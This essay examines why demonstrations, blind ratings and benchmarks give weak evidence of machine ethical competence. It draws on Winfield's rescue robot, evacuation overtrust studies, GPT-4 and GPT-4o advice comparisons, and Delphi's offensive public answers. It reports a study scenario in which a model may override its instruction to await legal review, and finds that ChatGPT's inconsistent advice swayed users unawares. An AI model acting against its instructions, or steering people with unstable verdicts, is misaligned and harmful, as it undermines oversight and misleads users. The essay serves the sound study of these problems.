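# Unwarranted trust from demonstrations of machine ethical competence

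## What a demonstration can and cannot show

A machine has ethical competence if it acts acceptably because it responds to the morally relevant features of a situation, such as a person in danger. Companies, armies and researchers often want to convince others that a machine has this ability before anyone has used it much, so they offer demonstrations (films, staged scenarios and test scores) under conditions they have chosen. The public, buyers and regulators then have to decide how far to rely on the machine. Their trust is unwarranted when it goes further than the evidence supports. This problem arises with self-driving cars, weapons, chatbots that give moral advice, and the safety tests of the strongest AI models.

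### A robot, a hole and two stand-ins for people

A small robotics experiment illustrates much of the difficulty. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot, A, programmed to cross an arena of about two metres by two. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H drove straight ahead and steered around obstacles but could not sense a virtual hole in its path. The researchers gave A the hole's position, and a tracking system supplied the robots' positions.

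Twice a second, a simulator on a laptop projected the results of about 30 possible movements by robot A, looking ten seconds ahead. It gave each outcome two danger scores, one for A and one for the human, H. In the paper's worked illustration, 0 means safe, 4 a slow collision and 10 a fall into the hole. If A stands still, A scores 0 and the human scores 10. If A swerves into the human's path, both score 4. When the human is equally safe whatever A does, A takes the move that is safest for itself. Otherwise A takes the move that is least dangerous for the human, which in this illustration is the collision.

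With one H robot, the rule worked in every run. A left its course and cut in front of H, whose obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole. A film of any of these runs would look like a rescue. But Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, recalls that the team wanted something more than "we built it and it works just fine". So they added a second H robot, heading for the hole at the same time as the first.

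In 33 runs, A saved one of the two robots 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It always had time to save one. In the failures, A started towards one robot, turned almost at once towards the other, and ran out of time to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. Even the successes depended a good deal on chance, because the robots never started from exactly the same spot or at exactly the same moment. Sometimes the simulator registered one danger first, and A was already on its way to that robot before the second danger registered.

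A simple tie-breaking rule might well have stopped the dithering, so the 14 failures do not prove that the approach is hopeless. The team left such a rule out on purpose because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds, and they did not claim that the robot was ethical in any sense an ethicist would accept. But the runs with one stand-in gave no hint that the robot would fail in 42% of runs with two, and repeating them would not have revealed it.

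### Acceptable behaviour and the reasons behind it

Ethical competence requires different things in different jobs. A chatbot must give sound advice and take care with users who may be very young, frightened or thinking of suicide. A self-driving car must respect traffic law and the other people on the road, including those breaking the law, such as a pedestrian crossing against the light. A weapon must distinguish lawful targets from civilians and friendly forces. A demonstration can easily leave out the harder part of each job. A chatbot's sensible answer to a calm adult is weak evidence of how it will answer someone in crisis, and a demonstration on a clear road or against an isolated enemy vehicle requires the machine to distinguish very little.

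Zhu and Lazar (2026), philosophers who work on language models, hold in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that a highly capable system can operate safely in open-ended settings only if it can identify, understand and respond to moral reasons, and limit its behaviour accordingly. This requires more than moral performance, which means producing morally acceptable outputs by whatever process. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, focus on this difference in a 2026 *Nature* article. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, told his university's news service that "you can perform well but not understand" (UAB Reporter, 2026).

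Haas and colleagues call the main obstacle the facsimile problem. The problem, as Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, is that nothing in a language model's architecture guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the moral reasoning the answer appears to express. One reason for concern, according to May, is that the models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard moral test questions and experts' commentary on them. A good answer to a well-known dilemma may therefore come from memory.

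The process behind a machine's good outputs doesn't matter for cases that someone has already checked. People rightly trust lifts, which have no ethical competence, because a lift does very few things and engineers know how each of them fails. The process matters when a machine will meet situations that nobody has tried. An observer then needs some reason to expect the good behaviour to carry over, and the best reason would be that the behaviour came from the features that make it good. May and his co-authors argue for tests of competence because proof of it is likely to be the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale.

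By this standard, Winfield's robot is almost the facsimile problem in reverse. Anyone can read its rule, and the rule responds to something morally relevant, the danger to H, but the robot performed badly as soon as there were two dangers. Language models, by contrast, often give good answers through a process that is hard to inspect.

One way to test how a model decides, without looking inside it, is to change a situation in ways that should make no moral difference and see whether its answer changes. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, did this with nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one job, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will do harm. The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same facts,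 raised the stakes in five steps, and ran every combination 100 times. With facts and stakes unchanged, rewording shifted the rate at which a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points, so in the extreme case a model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. Success in one job did not predict success in another.

The 99-point shift was the largest the researchers found, not a typical one. They also chose scenarios in which both options were defensible, where one would expect a model's answers to be least stable. Clear cases of right and wrong might produce much smaller shifts. Still, someone staging a demonstration may be able to determine the model's verdict by choosing the wording.

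Other evidence is more favourable to the models. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 ambiguous dilemmas, then asked each model the standard critical questions for the type of argument it had made. The models' defences of their arguments scored well above the minimum on every measure, which one would not expect from mere parroting. But each model whose reasoning the researchers could score switched argument types between its reasoning before the verdict and its final justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Two of the nine models also did most of the scoring, with people judging the cases where the two disagreed about a failure. It therefore remains unclear how much competence lies behind the performance, and the answer may differ by model and task.

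People are strongly inclined to read understanding into a good performance. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with far more understanding than its simple program justified. They want observers to separate what a system visibly does from claims about its underlying capacity, and they warn that better performance could strengthen the effect. A chatbot's awkward replies sometimes remind users that it is a program, and a more fluent chatbot gives fewer of these reminders. Researchers risk a similar mistake when they score models only on whether the final verdict is right. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations put too much weight on correct verdicts.

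### Trust, evidence and luck

Most definitions of trust involve risk. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) define trust as a belief that another party will act to reduce one's risk when one has something to lose. They calculate the risk as the loss if the other party fails, multiplied by the probability that it will. A demonstration mostly changes an observer's estimate of that probability. Someone who has watched a car take a difficult junction smoothly will think a failure less likely, and may get in.

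Trust in a system is warranted when the available evidence supports relying on it for the particular task and conditions, and reliance that goes beyond the evidence is overtrust. Psychologists often compare trust with what the system can actually do instead, as Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) do in *The Development of Overtrust*. By that standard, trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability, overtrust when it exceeds it, and distrust when it falls short.

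Trust that matches a system's true capability is usually also based on good evidence, but it can match by luck. Suppose two passengers have the same high trust in a self-driving car, one because she has studied years of accident figures and the other because he has seen an advertisement. If the car happens to be excellent, both are well calibrated, but only the first passenger's trust is warranted, because the second would have trusted a bad car just as much. Judging trust by the evidence behind it is more useful to a regulator or a buyer, because nobody knows a system's true capability when the decision is made. It is also fairer to people who relied on good evidence and were unlucky.

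Trust can also be too low. Ullrich and colleagues mention paper mill operators in the 1980s who would not rely on automatic controllers and so lost their benefit. A person who dismisses every demonstration as a trick will make this kind of mistake.

### People who followed a robot they had seen fail

A misleading demonstration would do limited harm if people lowered their trust whenever they saw a machine do badly. Paul Robinette and colleagues tested something close to this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and did not tell them the real purpose of the study. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it went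 to the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before finding the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said that it had broken down.

The volunteer then shut the door, completed a survey and read a magazine article. Meanwhile the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke, lit up in red, and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit the volunteer had come in through.

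All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, though half had watched it perform badly only minutes before. The researchers tried other kinds of failure in smaller exploratory trials. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the safe way they had come in. Wagner and colleagues later reported that, across the whole study, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not.

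The sample is small, but the effect is so large that chance is not a serious explanation. The cause is harder to identify, and Wagner and colleagues consider several possibilities. The volunteers may not have thought that the robot's bad navigation on the way in had any bearing on an evacuation, although most of them had noticed the mistake. Some said that they never felt in immediate danger, or that they attributed the smoke to the experiment, and ethical rules forbid researchers to create real danger. Many had not noticed the exit sign, and a person who takes the only way out they see hasn't really judged the robot. When asked, 81% said that following the robot meant that they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterwards from what they had just done.

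The same authors describe another team's study in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked student dormitory. Of the fifteen participants who thought it might be carrying a bomb, thirteen let it in anyway. That looks more like compliance than trust, though the difference may not matter much for safety, since the robot gets in either way.

Ullrich and colleagues found that demonstrating a robot's skill had little effect on trust, or only a temporary one, whereas trust rose quickly as the robot kept working without failure. They asked 110 people to imagine spending four weeks on safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable trip and a dull drive to a village from which they could check on the cat. They checked less often as the good days added up. The robot worked perfectly until it failed on three consecutive days in the fourth week,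 long enough for the cat to die if the participant had stopped checking.

Demonstrations may therefore matter less than one might fear, at least to people who go on to use the machine every day. The participants got new information about the robot each time they checked it. A legislator, a general or a first-time buyer has no such experience and may have little to go on besides a demonstration. Daily experience isn't a safe guide either, because three good weeks led the participants to stop checking.

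### Experiments, displays and the likeness of test to use

Before the evacuation study, the same researchers ran a simulated version in which online participants steered through mazes on a screen. After a single failure by the robot, the decision to follow it fell by 50% when the scenario was an emergency and by 30% when only a money bonus was at stake. The researchers therefore expected volunteers in the real corridor to abandon a robot that had got lost, but the volunteers did not. The simulated emergency differed from the smoky corridor in some way that affected whether people followed the robot, and no one had known what that difference was.

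The sociologist Trevor Pinch argued that a test supports a claim about use only if test and use are alike in the ways that matter, and that someone has to judge which ways those are. Donald MacKenzie, also a sociologist, found this question at the centre of disputes over the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. The test flights went from California across the Pacific to Kwajalein atoll, but in a war the missiles would have flown north, over the Arctic. Some engineers thought they could calculate the effect of the difference, while critics doubted it. More flights to Kwajalein would not have settled the dispute, because it was about whether the two routes were sufficiently alike.

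A demonstration of ethical behaviour has to resemble real use in more ways than a missile demonstration does, and it is less certain which ways matter. The number of people in danger turned out to matter for Winfield's robot. For some language models, the exact wording of the situation matters, which few people would have guessed.

Harry Collins, another sociologist of science, distinguished experiments from displays. Those who run an experiment do not know how it will come out, and specialists argue afterwards about what the result means. A display is performed to convince an audience, after enough preparation that the performers are confident of the outcome. Collins's best-known example dates from 1984, when Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a train at about 100 miles an hour into a flask of the kind that carries spent nuclear fuel. Television cameras filmed the crash,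 and the flask survived, as the board's engineers had expected from their earlier work. Critics replied that a flask could meet worse accidents, and the footage could not show whether it would survive them.

Winfield's third trial was an experiment in this sense. The team did not know what the robot would do when it had two people to save, and they published the runs in which it saved nobody. They could instead have filmed the second trial as a display, using the same robots and code.

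Displays can convince people even when specialists can see what is missing. Collins explains this in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* by saying that "distance lends enchantment". He argues that the further someone stands from the actual work, the more decisively perfect or decisively wrong it looks, so outsiders can be more certain than insiders. From a distance, a polished film can look like proof of competence and a single filmed failure like proof of incompetence.

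### How far a good film should move belief

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to estimate roughly how much a demonstration should change our confidence that a system is capable. We multiply the initial odds that the system is capable by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the system is capable, divided by the chance of seeing it if the system is not. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

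Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a car can handle a hard junction by itself. A car that lacks the ability still gets through by luck on 20% of attempts. The company films ten attempts and releases the best one. An incapable car fails all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so it yields at least one good film 89% of the time. A capable car almost always yields one. A good film is therefore only about 1.12 times as likely (1/0.89) with a capable car as with an incapable one. Multiplying the viewer's initial odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio raises the probability that the car is capable from 20% to about 22%.

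Now suppose the viewer believes that the film shows the only attempt. If a capable car succeeds 99% of the time, the ratio becomes 0.99 divided by 0.20, or about 5, and belief rises to 55%. The film is the same in both cases. The extra 33 percentage points are overtrust, and they arise entirely because the viewer doesn't know about the nine other attempts, which nobody outside the company saw.

In a better test, an outsider would choose twenty scenarios that the developer has never seen, and the car would have to pass them all. Suppose capable cars pass each scenario 99% of the time and incapable ones 80%, which makes each scenario much easier for an incapable car than the junction was. A capable car would pass all twenty with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and an incapable one with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Passing all twenty is therefore about 71 times as likely for a capable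 car, so a pass would raise the probability that the car is capable from 20% to 95%.

| What the viewer learns | Chance if capable | Chance if incapable | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of ten takes is good | about 100% | 89% | 22% |
| A single take, released whatever its outcome, is good | 99% | 20% | 55% |
| The car passes twenty unseen scenarios, independent of one another | 82% | 1.2% | 95% |
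| The car passes twenty scenarios that all stand or fall together | 99% | 80% | 24% |

The table includes the last row because the calculation for the twenty scenarios assumes independence, meaning that for a car of either kind, passing one scenario does not change the chance of passing the next. But real failures tend to cluster. If a car's cameras cannot cope with low sun, it may fail every scenario at dusk and pass every one at noon, so twenty scenarios at noon provide little more evidence than one. If all twenty share a single outcome, belief should rise only to 24%, hardly higher than after the company's film. If they fall into five groups of four, with a shared outcome inside each group, belief should rise to about 42%. Similarly, in Winfield's second trial, another hundred runs with one stand-in would have added almost nothing to what anyone knew about runs with two.

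The example also allows only two kinds of car, but the real world has others in between. A car that passes 95% of such scenarios will pass all twenty more than a third of the time, and one that passes only 86% will do so about one time in twenty. The "capable" car still fails one scenario in a hundred, which would be a terrible rate for a vehicle that meets thousands of pedestrians a week.

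## Chatbots rated as better moral advisers than people

Moral advice has no outcome that observers can easily agree on, unlike a car's test scenario, where they can see whether a pedestrian was hurt. Researchers have therefore shown people a chatbot's answers beside a human's, without saying which was which, and in several of these comparisons people preferred the chatbot's. Some journalists took this to mean that chatbots had better moral judgment than people.

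### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence. A judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this into a moral Turing test, in which the conversation is about right and wrong.

They noticed that a machine could fail this test by being too good, since a judge might recognise it by its unusually wise answers. So they also proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge decides which of the two is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. They suggested that the judge could also read descriptions of what the machine and the person had done, because someone who talks well about ethics may still behave badly. The studies that made headlines compared only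 what chatbots and people said.

The difficulty of the comparative test depends on which person the machine is compared with. A machine can give better advice than a careless person and still give poor advice.

### GPT-4 and the undergraduates

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues ran what they believed were the first systematic trials of the two tests. They used ten short scenarios, five about moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five about breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each one, a student and OpenAI's GPT-4 explained in a few sentences why the act was or was not wrong.

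The researchers selected answers in a way that favored the humans. They collected answers from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course and kept the ones their raters ranked highest, but they used GPT-4's first answer every time. A company that films ten takes of a demonstration and releases the best one favors its own product instead. The researchers did tell GPT-4 to be brief, because its answers were otherwise much longer, and they corrected the grammar on both sides. Still, the human answers came from introductory philosophy students, whom few people would consult about a serious moral problem.

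The paper's abstract reports the 299 US adults who completed the survey, but the analysis covers only the 286 who also passed the attention and comprehension checks. For each pair of passages, participants said which was better on ten qualities, or that they had no preference. Nobody had told them that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4 higher on seven qualities, including virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and intelligence. There was no significant difference on compassion, emotion or bias.

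The preference was widespread but not very strong. Each person's score could range from 10 in the students' favour to 10 in GPT-4's, and the overall median was 1.4 in GPT-4's favour. For someone who never answered "no preference", that means choosing GPT-4 in about 5.7 pairs out of ten. The median gap was 3 points for intelligence and only 1 point for virtue. The paper reports a large effect size (r = 0.64), but this statistic mostly reflects how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4 rather than how strongly.

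The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. The median participant got seven out of ten right. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the quality of its answers helped participants identify it, the problem Allen and his co-authors had foreseen.

### GPT-4o and a professional ethicist

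Other researchers compared chatbots with stronger human advisers. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten well-known advice columns. They showed each of 404 people one question with two answers, one from the columnist and one from ChatGPT. People found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic than the columnists'.

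In a paper posted in 2024 and published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and the Allen Institute for AI asked 900 people to rate advice from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", Appiah's *New York Times* advice column. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and nuance was the only measure on which the two did not differ significantly. The same team had 501 US adults compare explanations by the older GPT-3.5 with those of ordinary people, and the participants rated GPT-3.5's slightly higher. In both studies, participants often recognised the machine's text.

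*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) points out that GPT-4o's training data ran late enough to include at least some of the columns. The model may therefore have had an unfair advantage, because it could have been reworking Appiah's own published answers. Meincke and his co-authors avoided this problem by giving GPT-4 twenty dilemmas that the newspaper had printed after the model's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write more like him.

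With those changes, GPT-4's advice scored almost the same as the human advice when people rated single pieces on a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. When people saw both answers together, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Members of the public recruited online showed the clearest preference, choosing it 59.6% of the time, while MBA students at the Wharton business school chose it only 51.3% of the time.

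### How much of the preference is style

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the journal that had published the undergraduate study, attributes GPT-4's high ratings to its writing style. The original materials make this plausible. GPT-4's passages were on average a quarter longer than the students'. In the pair about the gunpoint robbery, both writers condemn the robber and mention his addiction, but the student writes that the act "has still affected the other man immensely", while GPT-4 writes of a "violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". Since the verdicts are the same, a rater who prefers one passage must be responding to the reasons or the wording. Aharoni and colleagues accept that reasons and wording are hard to separate, because readers use a writer's choice of words to work out what the writer means.

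Dillion's team also found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead, though not all of it.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tested the effect of style by changing it. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two GPT-3.5 models, then asked new participants whether they agreed with each answer. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with people's. The researchers then had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite the weaker model's answers to be shorter and to contain typing errors. With the rewritten answers, participants showed no clear preference in these dilemmas.

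This supports the stylistic explanation less than it seems to, because people had shown no statistically significant preference for the weaker model's original answers either, so the rewriting had little preference to remove. Neither the length of an answer nor its typing errors predicted whether people agreed with it. The near-tie between Appiah and GPT-4 imitating him also suggests that surface style isn't the full explanation, although Meincke and his co-authors acknowledge that their participants were judging substance and delivery together.

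In a cleaner test, one editor would rewrite both answers in the same plain style, and researchers would check whether raters still preferred the chatbot's. Until someone does this with a large sample, it is reasonable to think that style explains some of the effect, but unclear how much.

### Preferred, correct, or likely to act well

The design of these studies supports the claim that people prefer the chatbots' moral advice, but only under particular conditions. American adults read short texts once, usually about somebody else's problem and without knowing the source. The design does not support the claims that the advice is right or that a system which gives such advice would act well.

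Participants who score an answer as "more correct" are reporting their opinions, so a study would need some other standard to show that the advice is right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes this objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. An online worker who reads quickly might reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and Marcus sees no reason to treat the average of such reactions as more reliable than Appiah's judgment.

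Large groups often judge well even when their members do not, because individual mistakes cancel out, so 900 people favouring one answer might be evidence for it. But mistakes cancel only if they are independent. If most readers have a weakness for confident, well-organised prose, they will err in the same direction, and adding more readers won't help. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) makes a comparison with a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions. Such a system would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. In the same way, an adviser can get high ratings from nearly everyone because it shares their mistakes.

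Expert raters would be better evidence, and Meincke and his co-authors did recruit a panel of academics and clergy, who chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 55.5% of the time. But only 17 experts responded, and 11 of them made this comparison. The paper's confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%. Moreover, the experts were judging which advice was more useful to the reader, which is close to, but not the same as, judging which was right.

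The studies give the least support to the claim that a chatbot would act well. GPT-4 wrote paragraphs about other people's conduct, with nothing at stake and no action to take. Because of the facsimile problem, those paragraphs give little basis for predicting what the system would do if it controlled something. Aharoni and colleagues point out that criminal psychopaths, like GPT-4, can distinguish moral offences from breaches of convention. Later researchers treat conduct as a separate question. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 language models, examines whether the moral reasoning a model states matches the action it chooses, although the model only states its choice and does not carry it out.

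### Whether people follow the advice

People say they don't want moral advice from machines. Participants in the undergraduate study rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for it at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Meincke and his co-authors then tested how much of this reluctance remains after people have seen some advice. They divided 642 people into three groups and showed all of them dilemmas from Appiah's column.

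| What participants saw | How often they chose the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may partly reflect a change in the question, not just a successful demonstration. The researchers asked the first group whom they would prefer to get advice from, but asked the other groups which piece of advice was more useful. The difference between the second and third groups is easier to interpret, because both answered the same question about the same texts. Naming the source lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points. Garcia and colleagues found a similar prejudice in their participants, who agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had actually written them.

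*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment suggesting that this suspicion gives people little protection from bad advice. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, changing the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and some against.

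They then gave each of 1,851 US residents one of these answers, along with one of two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. They labelled half the answers as ChatGPT's and half as a moral adviser's. In both dilemmas, participants who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who read an argument against it. In the bridge dilemma, the difference was large enough to reverse the majority view. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

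The participants also underestimated how much the advice influenced them. When asked whether they would have reached the same judgment without it, 80% said yes. But the judgments they said they would have reached still differed according to which advice they had read, which should not happen if they could set the advice aside. They estimated that only 67% of other people would have reached the same judgment without the advice.

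The experiment has two weaknesses. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. They had planned this in advance, but it excludes 59% of the sample, and people who barely noticed the advice were probably less affected by it. The experiment also had no group without advice, so the results show how much the effects of the two kinds of advice differed, but not how much either changed the views people would otherwise have held. Evidence from real use would be more informative than either kind of experiment, but *Limitations of Computational Morality* still describes empirical studies of moral advisers' influence as scarce.

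Even so, the result matters for whether this trust is warranted, because the same system's advice moved some participants towards the sacrifice and others away from it. Their reliance on it therefore cannot have tracked the quality of its judgment. Philosophers also disagree about trolley dilemmas, and nudging someone from one defensible view of them to another does no obvious harm. It would be more worrying if the same thing happened when a person asked whether to report a relative to the police.

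### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Blind ratings cannot reveal this kind of inconsistency. Each participant in the undergraduate study saw only one GPT-4 answer to each question. If GPT-4 had given the opposite answer and written it equally well, the participant might still have preferred it to the student's answer.

More systematic tests have found several ways in which irrelevant details change a model's moral verdict. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, studied models that people use for advice. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models consistently favoured doing nothing over acting, a bias that Cheung and colleagues found to be stronger in the models than in people. The models also tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when two versions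 of a question were logically the same. If a nurse asked such a model whether she should report a colleague's mistake, it might answer no. If she asked instead whether she should keep quiet about it, it might also answer no. The advice she got would then depend on how she phrased the question, and either answer could read well.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could alter the models' responses. They conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments do not hold up. This casts doubt on both favourable and unfavourable findings, because a model that looks biased under one set of labels may look fair under another.

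Nearly all these results concern old models (ChatGPT in its first weeks, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). Even the two blind comparisons published in 2026 used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Newer models write better, so people would probably like their advice at least as much, but this is a guess. Newer models may also reach different verdicts. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person for the sake of several, from one version to a later one. However, Libert and colleagues still found sensitivity to wording in leading models in 2026.

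### What the press made of it

Neuroscience News ran the abstract of the undergraduate study under the headline *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, though the abstract describes people's ratings of short explanations. The Decoder wrote in its headline that GPT-4o outperforms "human experts", though the comparison included only one expert, Appiah. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, was more careful. It presented the undergraduate study as research into how convincing people find a machine's moral reasoning, and gave the correct number of participants. Scientific American wrote that chatbots "seem" as ethical as Appiah and included Marcus's objection, but it opened with Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist who credits language models with a "superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations".

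The exaggeration began in the papers, before journalists covered them. The title of Dillion's preprint includes the claim that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance". Meincke and his co-authors write carefully in their abstract about how people "perceive" the advice, but later they treat it as settled that AI can deliver ethical advice of expert quality, and say that the debate should move on to whether people will trust it. They even suggest that organisations might let users read a machine's recommendation before learning where it came from, though they add that this raises difficult questions about manipulation.

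Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own magazine, reports that Terwiesch used to love Appiah's column and stopped reading it after the experiment. It also reports that even ethics professors and clergy could not say whether the machine's advice was more or less useful than Appiah's. The panel had so few experts that the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

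## Delphi and the benchmarks for machine ethics

Blind comparisons of moral advice measure which answers people like. A benchmark seems more objective because it scores every system on the same test items by the same rule. In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that had scored above 90% on a benchmark of moral judgment. The institute also put Delphi on a public website, so its score can be compared with how it answered the public.

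### How Delphi learned its verdicts

Delphi took a short description of an action and returned a short verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe its training in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They started with a Google language model that had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million moral judgments, except for about 280,000 that they kept for checking and testing.

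About 87% of the Norm Bank came from a single older dataset. Its makers had gathered everyday situations from two Reddit forums, the "Dear Abby" advice column and a collection of very short stories, and had paid crowdworkers to write a judgment of each. Delphi's makers used rules to generate more statements from these judgments. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the new version as a statement to reject. One of the smaller sources deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

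To score Delphi, the researchers showed crowdworkers its answers to samples of held-out items and asked whether each answer was plausible. The first version of the paper reported a score of up to 92.1%. The revised version reports 92.8%, the average of 91.2% on open questions and 94.3% on statements to accept or reject. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples to learn from and 82.8% with thirty.

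Other ways of scoring give a less impressive result. When Delphi had to sort actions into good, bad and a matter of personal discretion, it agreed with the label 80.4% of the time. Merging "good" with "discretionary" raised this to 93.5%, but a program that called every action acceptable would have scored 66.1%. The public mostly heard the simplest version, as in Discover's headline "Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas". Most of the items were everyday situations, such as ignoring a phone call or mowing the lawn late at night, rather than dilemmas.

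### What the public asked

The website opened on 14 October 2021, and people soon found offensive answers. The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi* (2021) collected many of them. Delphi rated a white supremacist slogan "good". It also ranked being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay in a feature that compared two statements. The institute appears to have switched that feature off soon afterwards.

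Many of the failures depended on wording. Delphi condemned drunk driving but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". Adding "if it makes everyone happy" could win its approval for almost anything, including genocide, and adding "without apologizing" to "making pancakes" led it to call the activity rude. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to tick three boxes accepting terms and conditions before asking a question.

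These examples don't show how often Delphi failed, because they are as selective as a company's promotional film. Visitors were trying to provoke it, and they shared the worst answers from what eventually became more than four million queries. The researchers later tested Delphi more systematically, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*). They combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them. The average failure rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation.

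The zero for sexual orientation shows how much the result depends on how the question is asked. The researchers' check used single statements about rights, while visitors had got a homophobic answer by asking the first version to compare two statements, so both results can be accurate.

### Why the accuracy figure was a poor guide

Held-out items are new to the model, but they come from the same pool as its training items. Accuracy on them estimates how the model would do on more questions from that pool. It provides little evidence of how the model would do on questions from other sources, such as those the public asked.

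A hypothetical example shows how much the mix of questions can affect accuracy. Suppose a model gives an acceptable verdict on 93% of everyday questions but only 40% of provocative ones. If 1% of the test questions are provocative, the model scores 92.5% on the test. If half of the public's questions are provocative, its accuracy in use is 66.5%. A larger test drawn from the same pool would make the test score more precise, but it would not measure accuracy in use.

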